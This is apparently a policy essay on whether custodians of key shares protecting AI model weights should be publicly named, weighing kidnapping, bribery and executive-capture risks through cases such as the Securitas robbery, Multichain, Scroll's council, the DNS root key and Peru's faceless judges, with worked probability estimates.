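1. Prosecutors said that an employee at the depot gave the gang the manager's name. They also said that he filmed the inside of the building with a tiny camera.
2. In January 2006, somebody used a computer at a defendant's mother's house to look up the name and the word "Kent" on Tracesmart, a people-search service. They repeated the search ten times that day.
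3. On 31 January, two people drove to the manager's home town to look at his house. Police later recovered a video of it.
4. Somebody tried to get a picture of his wife, and failed because she didn't answer the door.
5. Three weeks after the visit, the gang kidnapped the family.

Once the gang had the name, it needed a commercial website and a drive to find the house. A published register would have given the gang the name, but the gang would still have needed someone inside to learn the depot's layout, and that employee could easily have supplied the name too.

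That last point is weaker for weight custodians. An outsider who keeps a share at home has no loading bay to film and no shift pattern, so the name is a larger part of what an attacker needs to know to get the share. Recruiting an insider is also risky for a gang, because insiders get noticed. One colleague told the jury that the alleged insider had asked why both doors couldn't open at once. Publishing the names would let an attacker reach the custodians without leaving that kind of trail, although stealing the encrypted file would probably still require an insider.

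In both robberies, a keyholder whose family had been held came under suspicion. Prosecutors charged one of the Belfast keyholders. At the Securitas trial, a defence barrister suggested that the manager had faked his own abduction, though the court also heard that he was not the inside man, according to KentOnline's *Depot manager 'was not inside man' in £53m heist*. A coerced keyholder looks the same on camera as a corrupt one, so a custodian who gives up a share at gunpoint may spend years proving it. That is a good reason for the duress codes that some signers already use.

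### Months of friendly contact

Attackers need a different kind of access to deceive keyholders than to use violence against them. In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, after months of in-person contact. In the days before the theft, Drift had changed the signers of the account that controlled the exchange and lowered the number of approvals required.

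Either the signers' names were not public and the thieves succeeded without them, or the names were public and finding them was a small part of an operation that took months of meetings. Somebody who spends half a year getting to know an organisation's staff will probably learn who approves things, because people mention it when they complain about having to get up for a signature.

Secrecy would therefore be a weak defence against this kind of attacker, unless the custodians had no social or working connection with the developer. A custodian can keep their share secret from the people they meet at a conference only if nobody else there knows about it. The lower threshold did more damage than any published list of names could have. When a quorum shrinks from four people to two, the attacker needs to fool half as many people, and the remaining custodians have fewer colleagues who might notice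 something odd.

### Jurors named in an indictment

In August 2023, a grand jury in Fulton County, Georgia, indicted Donald Trump and 18 others over attempts to overturn the state's 2020 election result. The indictment listed the grand jurors' names, as is standard in Georgia. Within days, people posted threats and what they claimed were the jurors' addresses online, and the county sheriff's office began investigating.

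The threats against the jurors are the clearest example of publication leading directly to danger. The jurors' names came from a public official document, and most of the people who made threats probably would not have found them otherwise. Unlike in the cryptocurrency cases, the jurors had nothing to hand over and nobody stood to gain any money.

Georgia grand juries often return indictments with the jurors' names attached, though, and hardly anybody looks at them. These jurors were threatened because their names were attached to a decision that millions of people hated. The threats came too late to change that decision. Custodians would have more to fear because they stay in office and vote again, so a threat after one refusal could affect the next vote.

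Custodians would mostly approve things the public would never hear about, such as moving a backup to a new data centre. But one of them might some day refuse to release a model that a government wanted, or approve releasing one that many people thought dangerous. If the public knew only that three of five had agreed, angry people could still threaten all five. Keeping the individual votes secret would give only a little protection to the two who had voted the way the angry people wanted.

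### Sixteen years of named root key custodians

The people who help guard the internet's root key have been publicly listed since 2010, and there is no well-known report of anyone kidnapping, bribing or threatening one of them over it. Supporters of publication could reasonably cite this record, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Twenty-one seats over about sixteen years make some 340 person-years of service. When nobody has seen an event in that much time, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true rate, with 95 percent confidence, at three divided by the number of years:

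3 ÷ 340 ≈ 0.9 percent a year

For five custodians serving ten years, a rate of 0.9 percent would mean a 36 percent chance that somebody attacks at least one of them. So the clean record is consistent with no danger and also with a danger that most people would refuse to accept for their families. (The calculation assumes that an attack would have become public, which is doubtful for a bribe that worked, or for one that a custodian quietly turned down.)

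There is also little reason to attack them. The vault protects the key, so none of them has ever held anything a gang could quickly turn into money. Their record shows that a public list of keyholders can exist for years without attracting unstable people, but their job is dull and little known outside the field, whereas custody of the most powerful AI models would attract more interest.

### What a name is worth to different attackers

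A published name helps a common criminal a lot. RAND's weakest class of attacker has a few days and up to $1,000, which is not enough to recruit an insider or search a stranger's life for hints of a secret role. With a name, the same attacker can find an address in an afternoon. But the criminal can't make money from one share. The most likely result is a failed attack that hurts somebody, and this becomes more likely the more the press describes custodians as holding the keys to something priceless. For this kind of attacker, published names look most dangerous when custodians keep their shares at home, and least dangerous when everybody can see that a single custodian has nothing to sell.

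A state intelligence service would gain much less from published names. RAND assumes that leading state-backed groups have about 100 people for a year, or 1,200 person-months. If finding each of five hidden custodians took two person-months, the search would use ten, or less than one percent of the total. The service might also have the names already, from the company's own records. Secrecy still adds some risk for the service, since somebody may notice the search, but that benefit seems modest compared with what the public loses by being unable to check who the custodians are.

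Publication helps angry members of the public the most, because without a name there is usually nobody to be angry at except the company. They rarely have the patience to search for a name, and their motive doesn't depend on the value of a keyholder's share. The Georgia case suggests that the danger arrives suddenly after a particular decision, so a developer could pay for home security and arrange police contacts before any decision likely to be controversial. Keeping individual votes secret would help a little. Publishing names only after a custodian's term would help more, though it would do little to catch a stand-in.

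### What evidence would settle it

The obvious test would compare signers whose names are public with signers whose names are not. Blockchain networks already provide both kinds, since Base hides the people who sign for six organisations and other networks name theirs. Unfortunately, attacks are rare enough that the comparison would need an enormous number of signers. Suppose attackers go after 0.5 percent of unnamed signers a year and 1 percent of named ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that doubling at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study would need about

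7.84 × (0.005 + 0.01) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

years of service in each group, where 7.84 is the constant for those two percentages. That is 470 signers for ten years, or 39 councils of twelve, on each side. The two groups would also have to be alike in how much money they controlled, which they wouldn't be.

We could learn more from individual attacks on keyholders if someone recorded whether the keyholder's name was public, whether the attacker got it from the public source, how many approvals the account needed, and whether the attacker knew that number. None of the published counts includes the last two. Ordekian and colleagues did not study how attackers identify ordinary owners or whether data breaches play a part, leaving both questions to future research.

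French courts may be the first to show, at least in part, how attackers find their targets. In April 2026, prosecutors there announced charges against 88 suspects in 12 investigations, and to prove their cases they will probably have to explain how each gang chose which house to attack. If the gangs usually relied on stolen tax files, a public list of names without addresses would help attackers less than advocates of secrecy assume. The case for publishing custodians' names would be much weaker if the gangs mostly started from company websites and conference photographs.

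## What is lost when a quorum falls, and how likely that is

So far, criminals have mostly attacked keyholders who guarded money. Those keyholders' experience applies to custodians of model weights only if losing a quorum would do similar damage. The table compares the internet's root key, money in shared custody and model weights on four points.

| | Root key | Money | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
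| Would outsiders see the misuse? | Only if a victim kept a forged answer | Yes, on a public ledger | Probably not |
| Could anyone undo it? | Yes, by replacing the key, which takes about a month or more | Sometimes, if somebody can freeze the money or the thief returns it | No |
| Who would want it most? | Somebody who can also intercept internet traffic | Any thief | States and rival developers |
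| What if custodians can't or won't act? | Delay | The owners can't reach their money | Little harm while the developer has a working copy |

### Replacing the root key

A thief who had the root key could sign false answers, but would also have to deliver them to the victim in place of the true ones. The thief would need to control part of the network between the victim and the real servers, which is easiest for a government or somebody inside an internet provider. Each forged answer carries a signature, so a victim who kept a copy could prove the theft, but few people keep such copies. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) says staff will notice a lost key no later than the next ceremony that needs it, but sets no such limit for noticing a stolen one.

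Once the operator, PTI, knows about a theft, the plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Within 48 hours PTI warns the public and, if it can't hold a ceremony soon enough, publishes an interim key.
2. The people who run resolvers, the servers that look up names on users' behalf, get at least 30 days' notice to install the new key.
3. Verisign can then switch to the new key alone, with a notice that revokes the old one.
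4. PTI creates the permanent replacement at a ceremony, which it must schedule within 90 days.

PTI can publish a replacement in two days, but many resolvers could keep accepting the thieves' signatures for a month. If the thieves took every copy, PTI couldn't revoke the old key, because the revocation needs a signature from that key. Administrators would then have to install the new key by hand.

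DNSSEC-Tools' *Emergency KSK Rollover (KSK Compromise)*, a guide for administrators of ordinary domains, treats convincing false data as worse than an interruption, so it accepts a period when nobody can verify answers. That choice is harder at the root, where a resolver that checks signatures stops working if it lacks the new key.

Many resolvers automatically install a new root key if the current key has signed it and it stays in place for 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a forger would therefore need control for over a month before resolvers trusted a false root key. A thief with the real key could forge answers at once, but would also need a month of uninterrupted control to plant a new key that survived the stolen key's revocation.

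ICANN has changed the root key only twice, in 2018 and 2026, both times as planned maintenance, so nobody has tried the emergency plan on a real theft. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign and ICANN, describe the planned process in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. The first change was due in 2017, but the two organisations delayed it for a year when data from resolvers suggested that some lacked the new key. In 2023 ICANN created a replacement key and then abandoned it because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the machines that protected it.

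The current key dates from mid-2024, and ICANN published it in January 2025. About 500 days later, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their keys had it. ICANN kept both keys valid in the meantime (ICANN, 2026). The new key took over on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, ICANN said four days later that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems were affected. ICANN is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

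Replacing a key is slow, but almost everyone who relied on the old key ends up protected again. Seven years after ICANN revoked the original 2010 key, about 3.5 percent of the reporting resolvers still have it stored.

### Stolen money

Bitcoin and Ethereum publish every transfer, so anybody can watch stolen coins move, but people can stop only some of them. Circle, the company that issues the one-dollar token USDC, can block it. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives the example of dYdX v3, an exchange that supported only USDC, where Circle could have prevented any user from withdrawing. This power is a risk to honest users, but it could also stop a thief. Nobody has it over ether, Ethereum's own currency, so a thief has reason to swap stolen USDC for ether as fast as possible.

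Otherwise recovery depends largely on finding the thief or on the thief's goodwill. The attacker who exploited Liquid's software in September 2026 returned about 85 percent of the bitcoin. Even when nothing comes back, the owners know how much they lost and could have insured against the loss.

### A stolen model

Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft. Even a government would struggle to find the machines running the copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study of how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, recommends tracking AI chips through the supply chain, partly because secret data centres may be difficult to detect. It also proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that each group could answer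 requests but the groups could not easily train a large model together. These limits wouldn't stop a thief from using a stolen model, because it is already trained. Most of the methods the study reviewed also needed years of research before anyone could use them.

The developer also can't revoke stolen weights the way it could revoke a stolen key. It can warn people and help them prepare for what the model can do. Newer models will eventually make the stolen one less valuable commercially, but if it can help someone build a weapon today, it will still be able to in ten years.

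Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat to a treaty. They suggest that the United States might not need a treaty if chip export controls and very strong weight security kept it ahead. On that view, a rival government would want the weights in order to catch up, and could pay far more than a criminal would. The most capable attackers in RAND's classification have up to $1 billion, enough to offer each of three custodians over $300 million. So the gangs behind the French attacks are a poor guide to who would seriously pursue the weights.

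### When custodians can't or won't act

Wessels and Arends report that when the pandemic kept the root's officers from travelling, they attended ceremonies remotely in 2021, and that normal sessions resumed in 2022. For more serious cases, IANA's contingency procedure lets officers send in their metal keys by courier. Staff can also prepare extra signatures in advance if they expect a long disruption and, as a last resort, create a temporary key outside the vault, on camera. If every copy of the key failed, Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures.

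People whose money depends on a quorum have more to lose. Scroll, the rollup that later dissolved its council, let a small group pause the network indefinitely in an emergency, but only a majority of the council could restart it. As L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* explains, a group large enough to block that majority could have kept the network frozen. Scroll responded by letting a minority of the council restart it too.

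L2BEAT has since proposed that a network should keep its guarantees to users even if its council disappears for good. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a reply on the forum of another rollup, Starknet, objects that this asks too much of networks at the middle stage.

Losing a quorum does less harm when the keys protect weights, because a model in service is already decrypted. If three of five custodians vanished, customers wouldn't notice, and the developer could encrypt a fresh copy and appoint new custodians. It would lose only what existed solely in encrypted form, such as an old model, or a backup it needed after a fire at its data centres.

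An AI developer therefore does not need an emergency override like ICANN's, which the developer's own executives could abuse. It can also set a higher threshold, because losing the quorum more often to refusals and accidents would do it little harm.

### Paying custodians to do nothing

A briber can pay custodians to approve something or pay them to stay silent. L2BEAT shows how much cheaper silence can be, using the rollup OP Mainnet. Anyone could challenge a false result that the network posted to Ethereum, but the OP Foundation could suspend that system in an emergency and post results itself. A security council of 13 could reverse a false result with ten votes. L2BEAT describes a hypothetical attack:

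1. The foundation suspends open challenges.
2. It bribes four council members not to act, which leaves nine, one short of ten.
3. It posts a false result.
4. It waits seven days for the result to become final, and takes everyone's money.

Raising the threshold made the attack easier because the council had to act to prevent the theft. If it needed all 13 votes, bribing one member would be enough to stop it. L2BEAT decided that OP Mainnet should no longer count as Stage 1 and gave networks six months to adapt. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* likewise explains that where a working proof system rejects false results by itself, the attacker has to pay a majority to actively approve the change.

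It is probably also easier to get each member to stay silent than to sign, because signing leaves a record, while a member who does nothing can claim their phone battery died.

Under the usual rule for weights, the file stays locked if custodians don't respond, so bribing them to stay silent would only cause delay. A developer in a hurry might prefer a rule that lets it open the backup after seven days unless three of five custodians object. It would then have to silence only three, and a custodian who was in hospital would count as one of them without a bribe. If one objection were enough to stop the process, the developer would have to silence all five. L2BEAT suggests something similar for Starknet, where the council was supposed to protect users from censorship. If less than a quarter of its members could force a blocked transaction through, a censor would need to control more than three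 quarters of them.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how protection from outsiders trades off against the risk of capture. Every input is an assumption:

- The scheme is 3-of-5, and custodians refresh their shares every year, so an attacker has to get three within one year.
- An attacker has a 2 percent chance a year of getting a given custodian's share if the names are secret, and a 10 percent chance if they are public.
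- These chances are independent of one another.

If *p* is the chance for one custodian, the chance of losing at least three shares in a year is

Q(*p*) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four custodians from five. This gives 0.008 percent for secret custodians and 0.86 percent for named ones. Naming makes each custodian five times as likely to lose a share, but makes the loss of a quorum about 110 times as likely.

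*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), models security councils in much the same way, with an independent 10 percent chance that each member fails. Blockchain.News' *Vitalik Buterin Discusses Ethereum Rollup Security Stages* reports his result for the simplest case as 0.2728 percent, the same as this method gives for a 4-of-7 council. His 10 percent was also an assumption, and it covered members who refuse to sign as well as those who sign something they shouldn't.

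The secret list might also leak. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of that each year, and that a leak exposes the custodians as much as publication would. The chance of losing a quorum under secrecy is then

S = 0.99 × Q(0.02) + 0.01 × Q(0.10) ≈ 0.016 percent

or about double the figure without leaks.

Capture works in the other direction. Let *d* be the amount by which secrecy raises the yearly chance that the developer's leaders capture a quorum without anyone noticing. If capture and outside theft are equally bad, secrecy is worth having only while

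*d* < Q(0.10) − S = 0.856 − 0.016 = 0.84 percentage points

That is one extra undetected capture in about 119 years. With ten developers using custodians, we would expect one every 12 years. No record of past behaviour could show whether a developer was above or below the one-in-119-years rate.

For a 5-of-9 scheme, the chance of losing a quorum is

Q(*p*) = 126*p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁴ + 84*p*⁶(1 − *p*)³ + 36*p*⁷(1 − *p*)² + 9*p*⁸(1 − *p*) + *p*⁹

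and the other steps are the same. The table adds 4-of-5 for comparison.

| Scheme | Secret | Secret, with leaks | Named | Secrecy stops paying when *d* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.016% | 0.86% | 0.84 points |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 0.0005% | 0.046% | 0.045 points |
| 5-of-9 | 0.00004% | 0.0009% | 0.089% | 0.088 points |

Secrecy helps much less in the larger scheme, because an attacker is already unlikely to compromise five named custodians within a year. A developer that wants to publish names can therefore recover much of the lost protection by raising the threshold. Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 makes the loss of a named quorum almost 19 times less likely without recruiting anybody, and the developer's leaders would then need four stand-ins instead of three. The drawback is that any two custodians can block a quorum, which is tolerable for weights.

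The results depend heavily on the 10 percent rate assumed for named custodians. At 5 percent, the limit for 3-of-5 would fall from 0.84 points to 0.11, and at 20 percent it would rise to 5.7. The clean record of the root key's custodians suggests a much lower rate, but those custodians are less tempting targets. Ten percent seems high to me for an ordinary year and possibly low for a year when a major government wanted the weights.

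The calculation also treats losing a quorum as losing the weights. An outside thief would also need the encrypted file, which the developer's leaders already have. If a thief with three shares had a 10 percent chance of getting the file, secrecy would prevent only a tenth as many thefts, and the limit would fall to 0.084 points for 3-of-5. I think this is the most important correction, and it favours publishing names.

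The danger to custodians favours secrecy. If five named custodians each face a 10 percent chance per year of a successful attack, we would expect one such attack every two years, compared with one every ten years if their names were secret. With nine named custodians, we would expect one almost every year. A larger scheme protects the weights better but puts more families at risk, and a formula for the chance that a quorum falls does not include that risk.

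### Custodians who fall together

The weakest assumption is that members fail independently. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin called his own assumptions imperfect and warned of "common mode failures", in which one cause affects several members at once. A leaked list of members is one example. In the 5-of-9 scheme above, leaks account for about 96 percent of the risk that remains when the names are secret.

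Custodians who share an employer can all receive the same order from one boss. Taiko's council has nine members and a threshold of seven, and L2BEAT reports that Taiko's team chose all nine and that some are Taiko employees. Custodians in one city are within reach of the same court and gang. Custodians who use the same device are exposed to the same bugs, as Liquid's keyholders were.

If one such event has a 0.1 percent chance each year of giving an attacker every share at once, the risk under secrecy rises from 0.016 to 0.116 percent for 3-of-5 and from 0.0009 to 0.101 percent for 5-of-9. The four extra custodians then cut the risk by only about an eighth, rather than by a factor of more than 17.

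If the shared cause is equally likely with and without names, the break-even point hardly moves. But outsiders who saw the names might notice that three custodians work for the same firm and press for a change. If that removed the 0.1 percent risk, the break-even point for 3-of-5 would fall from 0.84 points to 0.74. For 5-of-9 it would fall below zero, so naming would be better even if secrecy did not make capture more likely. Publishing employers and cities without names would also bring some of this benefit.

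Coordinated attacks on the custodians, by contrast, strengthen the case for secrecy. The Belfast gang took both keyholders on the same night, and an attacker who already has two shares has a strong reason to put all remaining resources into getting a third. If two successes always led to a third, the chance of losing a 3-of-5 quorum would equal the chance of losing at least two shares, which is 8.1 percent for named custodians and 0.46 percent for secret ones, allowing for leaks. Secrecy would then be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of undetected capture by more than 7.7 percentage points, about nine times the earlier limit.

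Approaching everyone at once is risky for a briber, however. If each of five custodians had an even chance of reporting the offer, it would go unreported only about 3 percent of the time. A report helps if the custodians can then refresh their shares before the attacker has three. Regular refreshing helps even without a report. If each named custodian has a 10 percent chance of being compromised each year, the chance of losing a quorum over five years is about 4 percent if they refresh annually and 33 percent if they never do.

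## Whether published names reveal capture and quiet replacement

Keeping key holders' names secret hides them from thieves and critics, but normally not from the executives they are supposed to restrain. An executive can therefore still appoint a friend as a key holder, and reporters trying to identify that friend have nothing to start from.

The exception is a scheme in which an outside body recruits the custodians and keeps their names from the company. But that body could then replace a custodian without the company or the public noticing.

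The case for publication depends on whether published names expose capture. The 2023 collapse of Multichain is a hard test of this, because many keyholders turned out to depend on one person.

### Twenty-one servers in one account

Multichain moved cryptocurrency between blockchains by locking customers' coins on one chain and issuing matching tokens on another, so whoever controlled its keys could take the locked coins. Before the service collapsed, Lavi_54 and dabar_90 reported in *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment* that 21 servers each held a share of the key and that 11 had to cooperate to sign anything.

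Multichain had told customers that separate parties controlled these servers. In LI.FI's interview *Let's Talk Cross-Chain*, Multichain's team called them "independent entities" and said the design had no single point of failure. *Multichain*, a profile by LI.FI, which routed its own customers through the service, described a mix of Multichain's servers and independent ones. According to a customer who later sued, Multichain's terms of use promised servers "incapable of one-person control".

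Multichain's own account of what happened, which Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* quotes at length, runs as follows:

1. On 21 May 2023, Chinese police detained the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, and took his computers, phones and hardware wallets.
2. The team contacted the people who operated the servers and learned that they could no longer log on. All the servers ran in Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could open.
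3. On 30 May the team announced that he had disappeared. On 4 June his family got into the account from his home computer.
4. On 7 July somebody moved customers' coins to unknown addresses. The account's records showed a login from the city of Kunming.
5. On 9 July his sister moved the remaining coins to addresses she controlled, saying she wanted to protect them. Police detained her four days later.

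The first transfer came to more than $127 million. The Block put the sister's transfer at $220 million, while Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* put it at about $107 million. If Multichain's statement is right, anyone who could log on to the cloud account could presumably access every key share, so one person could meet the 11-of-21 threshold alone.

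No court has tested that account. The Fantom Foundation, the customer who sued, won about $2.2 million in Singapore because Multichain didn't defend the case. Judge Mohamed Faizal (2024) stressed in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* that he was making no finding on whether the claims were true. Blockworks' *Multichain* reported that Chainalysis suspected an inside job. The US Justice Department later said it could not identify the hackers, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators*. Nobody has established who took the money, but the admission about the cloud account is credible because it was so damaging to the company.

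The evidence suggests that secret names did not hide all this, which weakens the case for publication. Lavi_54 and dabar_90 wrote that Multichain published a list of all its servers, that its team members ran many of them, and that most of the team was publicly identified. They concluded that no single party could steal the coins, because the team would need outsiders to reach 11. Their conclusion relied on counting operators, but the coins' security depended on who could open the account.

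The list left out where the servers ran and who could lock the operators out. Multichain's threshold signatures also hid which servers had signed. In The Defiant's *Multichain Says User Funds Safe in Response to Questions*, Lewellen of OpenZeppelin warned in autumn 2022 that this made it harder for the community to see how the key was managed. But an ordinary shared account would not have shown who controlled the signing keys either, because they could also have sat in one cloud account.

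The servers' behavior was the better clue. In 2022, L2BEAT's researchers noticed that customers' deposits had left the address meant to hold them, to supply funds elsewhere in the network. Lavi_54 and dabar_90 then examined one currency, DAI, and found about $117 million in circulation but could confirm only about $65 million in reserve. Multichain said it owned much of the difference. The reviewers concluded that the team had a strong influence over the servers, but still thought theft highly unlikely.

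A developer that copied its own weights would leave no such public trace, so outsiders would need another way to check the weights' custodians. A useful register would list the owner of the equipment storing each share and anyone else who can access it.

Someone also has to tell the public when custodians lose access. The operators had lost access by the end of May, but Multichain explained this to customers only on 14 July, a week after the first theft. A rule requiring any custodian who loses access to tell the public directly would have given customers several weeks to withdraw their coins.

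### What L2BEAT credits to known members

The best evidence in favour of known custodians is L2BEAT's July 2026 review of the security councils of Arbitrum, Optimism, Celo, Taiko and Scroll. L2BEAT concluded that councils resist capture when their members are elected, rotating, publicly known and technically capable. It attributed this mostly to how members are selected. It wrote that at Arbitrum, the company running the network can't count on any member to sign automatically, members often argue over proposals, and almost all check them with their own software.

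Celo's council has no elections or fixed rotation, which L2BEAT thinks makes it less accountable and less resistant to capture. Optimism holds elections, but the network's code doesn't enforce the results. The sitting council has to approve its own replacements, so members who want to stay can delay the change.

L2BEAT also found that attackers often target the signers of shared accounts with malware and deception, but have not yet succeeded against a security council. When all five councils existed, they had 54 seats in total. If each seat had been filled for three years, the councils would have 162 years of service without a successful attack. That record is encouraging, but by the rule of thumb applied earlier to the root key's custodians, it is too short to rule out a true rate of successful attacks as high as about 1.9 percent a year for each seat.

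Two things weaken the review as evidence for publishing names. L2BEAT credits four qualities together, and no council in the review has three of them without the fourth, so readers can't tell how much being publicly known contributes. L2BEAT is also close to its subject. Its co-founder sits on Arbitrum's council, and it writes that "we" once found an error in a Scroll upgrade, which suggests it took part in Scroll's council too.

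Scroll's council did well with much less disclosure. Scroll chose all twelve members itself, and only its internal documents showed which member held which signing address. But L2BEAT describes the members as independent, highly technical and very hard to deceive. Most of them checked upgrades before signing and often found mistakes in the instructions from Scroll's team.

### Scroll removes its council

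Scroll's council could be removed without anyone corrupting its members. In September 2025, Scroll assured users that the council would keep carrying out changes to the network, according to The Block's *Scroll DAO Foundation to step back from daily operations*. About seven months later, Scroll's *Governance Update* proposed dissolving the council and giving control to a group of administrators. The team said the council was used too little to justify its cost and aimed to complete the change within ten days, according to The Defiant's *Scroll Moves to Cut Security Council and Trim DAO as Struggles Mount*.

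On 1 June 2026, L2BEAT recorded that a 3-of-4 account belonging to Scroll's team had replaced the independent 9-of-12 council, and it lowered the network's rating to Stage 0. The administrators now need three signatures from their own colleagues instead of nine from outsiders.

L2BEAT calls this a decision by the team, but the team could not carry it out alone. According to Scroll's proposal, the decision needed the council's support, so presumably at least nine members signed to give up their own power. Outsiders could not match the signing addresses to members, so they could not ask a particular member why he or she had agreed. Publishing the match would have made each member answerable for that signature, but it might not have changed the result, since the members may well have thought that a company was entitled to stop paying for them.

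Everything important happened in public, on a forum and in the press, and the council still disappeared. L2BEAT objected mainly to the procedure. It thought the network's token holders should have voted, and that the usual seven-day delay was too short for a change like this and should have been at least 30 days.

Scroll's team could also bypass the council while the council existed. Over six days, the team used its own account to raise two settings that determine fees, and users overpaid. The council was formally responsible for protecting users from that kind of abuse, but it had not been assigned to monitor those settings and had no tools to do so. Custodians of weights could be in the same position if executives can use a decrypted copy on the company's servers.

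### Judges whom defendants could not identify

In the 1990s, Colombia and Peru hid the names of judges to protect them from violence, as a developer might hide the names of its key custodians. Drug traffickers and armed groups had murdered Colombian judges, and the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, threatened and killed Peruvian ones. Colombia ran special courts with anonymous judges from 1991 to 1999. Peru used anonymous judges in terrorism and treason cases from 1992 to 1997. These "faceless" judges typically sat behind one-way glass, spoke through devices that distorted their voices and signed with a code.

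In 1994, Peruvian military courts sentenced four Chileans to life imprisonment for treason, as alleged members of an armed group. The defendants did not know who their judges were, though the state did. In *Castillo Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the trials had violated the defendants' right to an independent and impartial tribunal. The armed forces were both fighting the insurgents and trying them, and senior military judges decided which of their subordinates were promoted.

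The Court thought that secrecy made this worse, because defendants who did not know a judge's identity could not assess whether the judge was competent. A separate rule in Peruvian law barred defendants from challenging any judge in these cases. If Peru had published the names and kept that rule, a defendant who learned that the judge was the prosecutor's brother still could not have challenged him.

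Secret custodians would have a similar weakness if the developer's leaders chose them, decided whether to renew their terms, and were the only people who knew their names. But the comparison is limited because a defendant has a personal stake in the judge's fairness and a legal right to a fair hearing. Nobody has a comparable right concerning a custodian, and a custodian can't send anyone to prison.

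The case does suggest who should learn the names if the public doesn't. A defendant's lawyer looks for bias because it would hurt the client, but an auditor paid by the developer has no such reason. A developer that keeps the list private could show it to people who would be harmed by a custodian who favored the developer, such as a government safety institute or employees concerned about how the model is used, and let them object. More people would then know who the custodians are.

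Even a successful challenge can come too late. The ruling arrived five years after the sentences, and Peru's highest military court refused to carry it out. The four got a new trial only after the government had fallen. A late ruling would help even less after a model was stolen, because no order could bring it back.

### What a name can't show

Several kinds of capture leave no trace in anything an outsider could look up about a named custodian:

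- An executive can put pressure on an honest custodian in private, for example by hinting that a research grant may not be renewed.
- A custodian can copy the share and give the copy away. The original stays where it was, and the custodian's history looks the same.
- Whoever created the shares could have kept the key, or made extra shares for themselves. The curve that gives five custodians their shares at x = 1 to 5 also gives a sixth at x = 6. A witnessed ceremony or a key that the custodians create jointly reduces this danger, but a list of names does not.
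- A stand-in may have a clean record, which is why OpenZeppelin warned that identity checks don't prove independence.

An invented example shows how much the last of these matters. Suppose the developer's leaders need three stand-ins to control a 3-of-5 scheme, and outsiders have a 30 percent chance each year of exposing any stand-in whose name is public. The leaders might install all three at once or one a year. The table gives the chance that all three are still unexposed when the third can act.

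| Public notice before a custodian takes a seat | All three at once | One a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34% |
| 30 days | 92% | 31% |
| 90 days | 77% | 26% |
| One year | 34% | 12% |

Publishing names without advance notice of replacements does nothing against leaders who replace three people in a day, because the stand-ins have power as soon as their names appear. Publication works much better against slow replacement, because the earlier stand-ins spend a year or two in public view. Requiring a long notice period before each replacement takes effect removes much of this difference.

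The results depend on the 30 percent figure. If the stand-ins are carefully chosen people with no visible tie to the company, 2 percent might be more realistic. Even with one appointment a year and a year's notice for each, the leaders would then succeed without exposure 89 percent of the time. Naming custodians is therefore a good defence against leaders who appoint obvious allies, but a poor one against leaders who take the time to choose carefully. It still forces leaders to find such people, and many executives probably don't know three of them.

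### A replacement record that would work

The root key's register lists retired holders, which is more than most keyholders publish, but not their reasons for leaving. Drift's signers changed only days before the theft, so a public entry would have given people little time to ask questions. It would be better to publish each new custodian's name, make them wait before taking over, and give somebody the power to object in the meantime.

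The entries below are invented. A developer that withholds names could put a sealed commitment in place of each one.

| Published | Takes effect | Change | Reason | Statement from the departing custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 30 May 2027 | Seat 3: Maria Lopez to Daniel Osei | End of term | "I leave by choice and have no concerns." |
| 9 June 2027 | 9 June 2027 | Seat 5 suspended and the other shares refreshed | Share possibly exposed | None received |
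| 2 August 2027 | 31 October 2027 | Threshold from 4-of-5 to 3-of-5 | Difficulty reaching custodians | Not applicable |

The record has to include dated entries for changes to the scheme as well as changes of people. Scroll's users could have lost the council even with a perfect list of its members. Each entry should include a hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry would change every later hash and people who had saved a copy would notice.

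A new custodian should be announced before taking the seat. L2BEAT's 30 days is a sensible minimum notice period for a structural change, and a new custodian should probably require longer, because outsiders need time to investigate someone they have never heard of. Emergencies don't require an exception. If a custodian dies or a share leaks, the others can refresh their shares at once and leave the seat empty until the successor's notice period ends. A 3-of-5 scheme would then temporarily be 3-of-4, so two custodians could block an unlocking, which is tolerable for weights.

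Changes that make it harder to unlock the weights, such as a suspension, can therefore happen immediately, but changes that could make it easier, such as a new custodian or a lower threshold, have to wait.

The ENS DAO, a group of token holders who govern a naming service on Ethereum, shows how little effort it takes to give a reason for replacing a keyholder. In 2026, avsa.eth's *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* proposed replacing the signer lefteris.eth with coltron.eth, the largest active delegate not yet on the council, because lefteris.eth was no longer active. An earlier version, ENS DAO's *Renewal of the Security Council*, had invited a week of discussion. Voters rejected the renewal, but the proposal would also have extended the council's term and replaced its code, so the vote doesn't show what they thought of the new signer. A developer should list each replacement separately,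 so that people can object to one without rejecting everything else.

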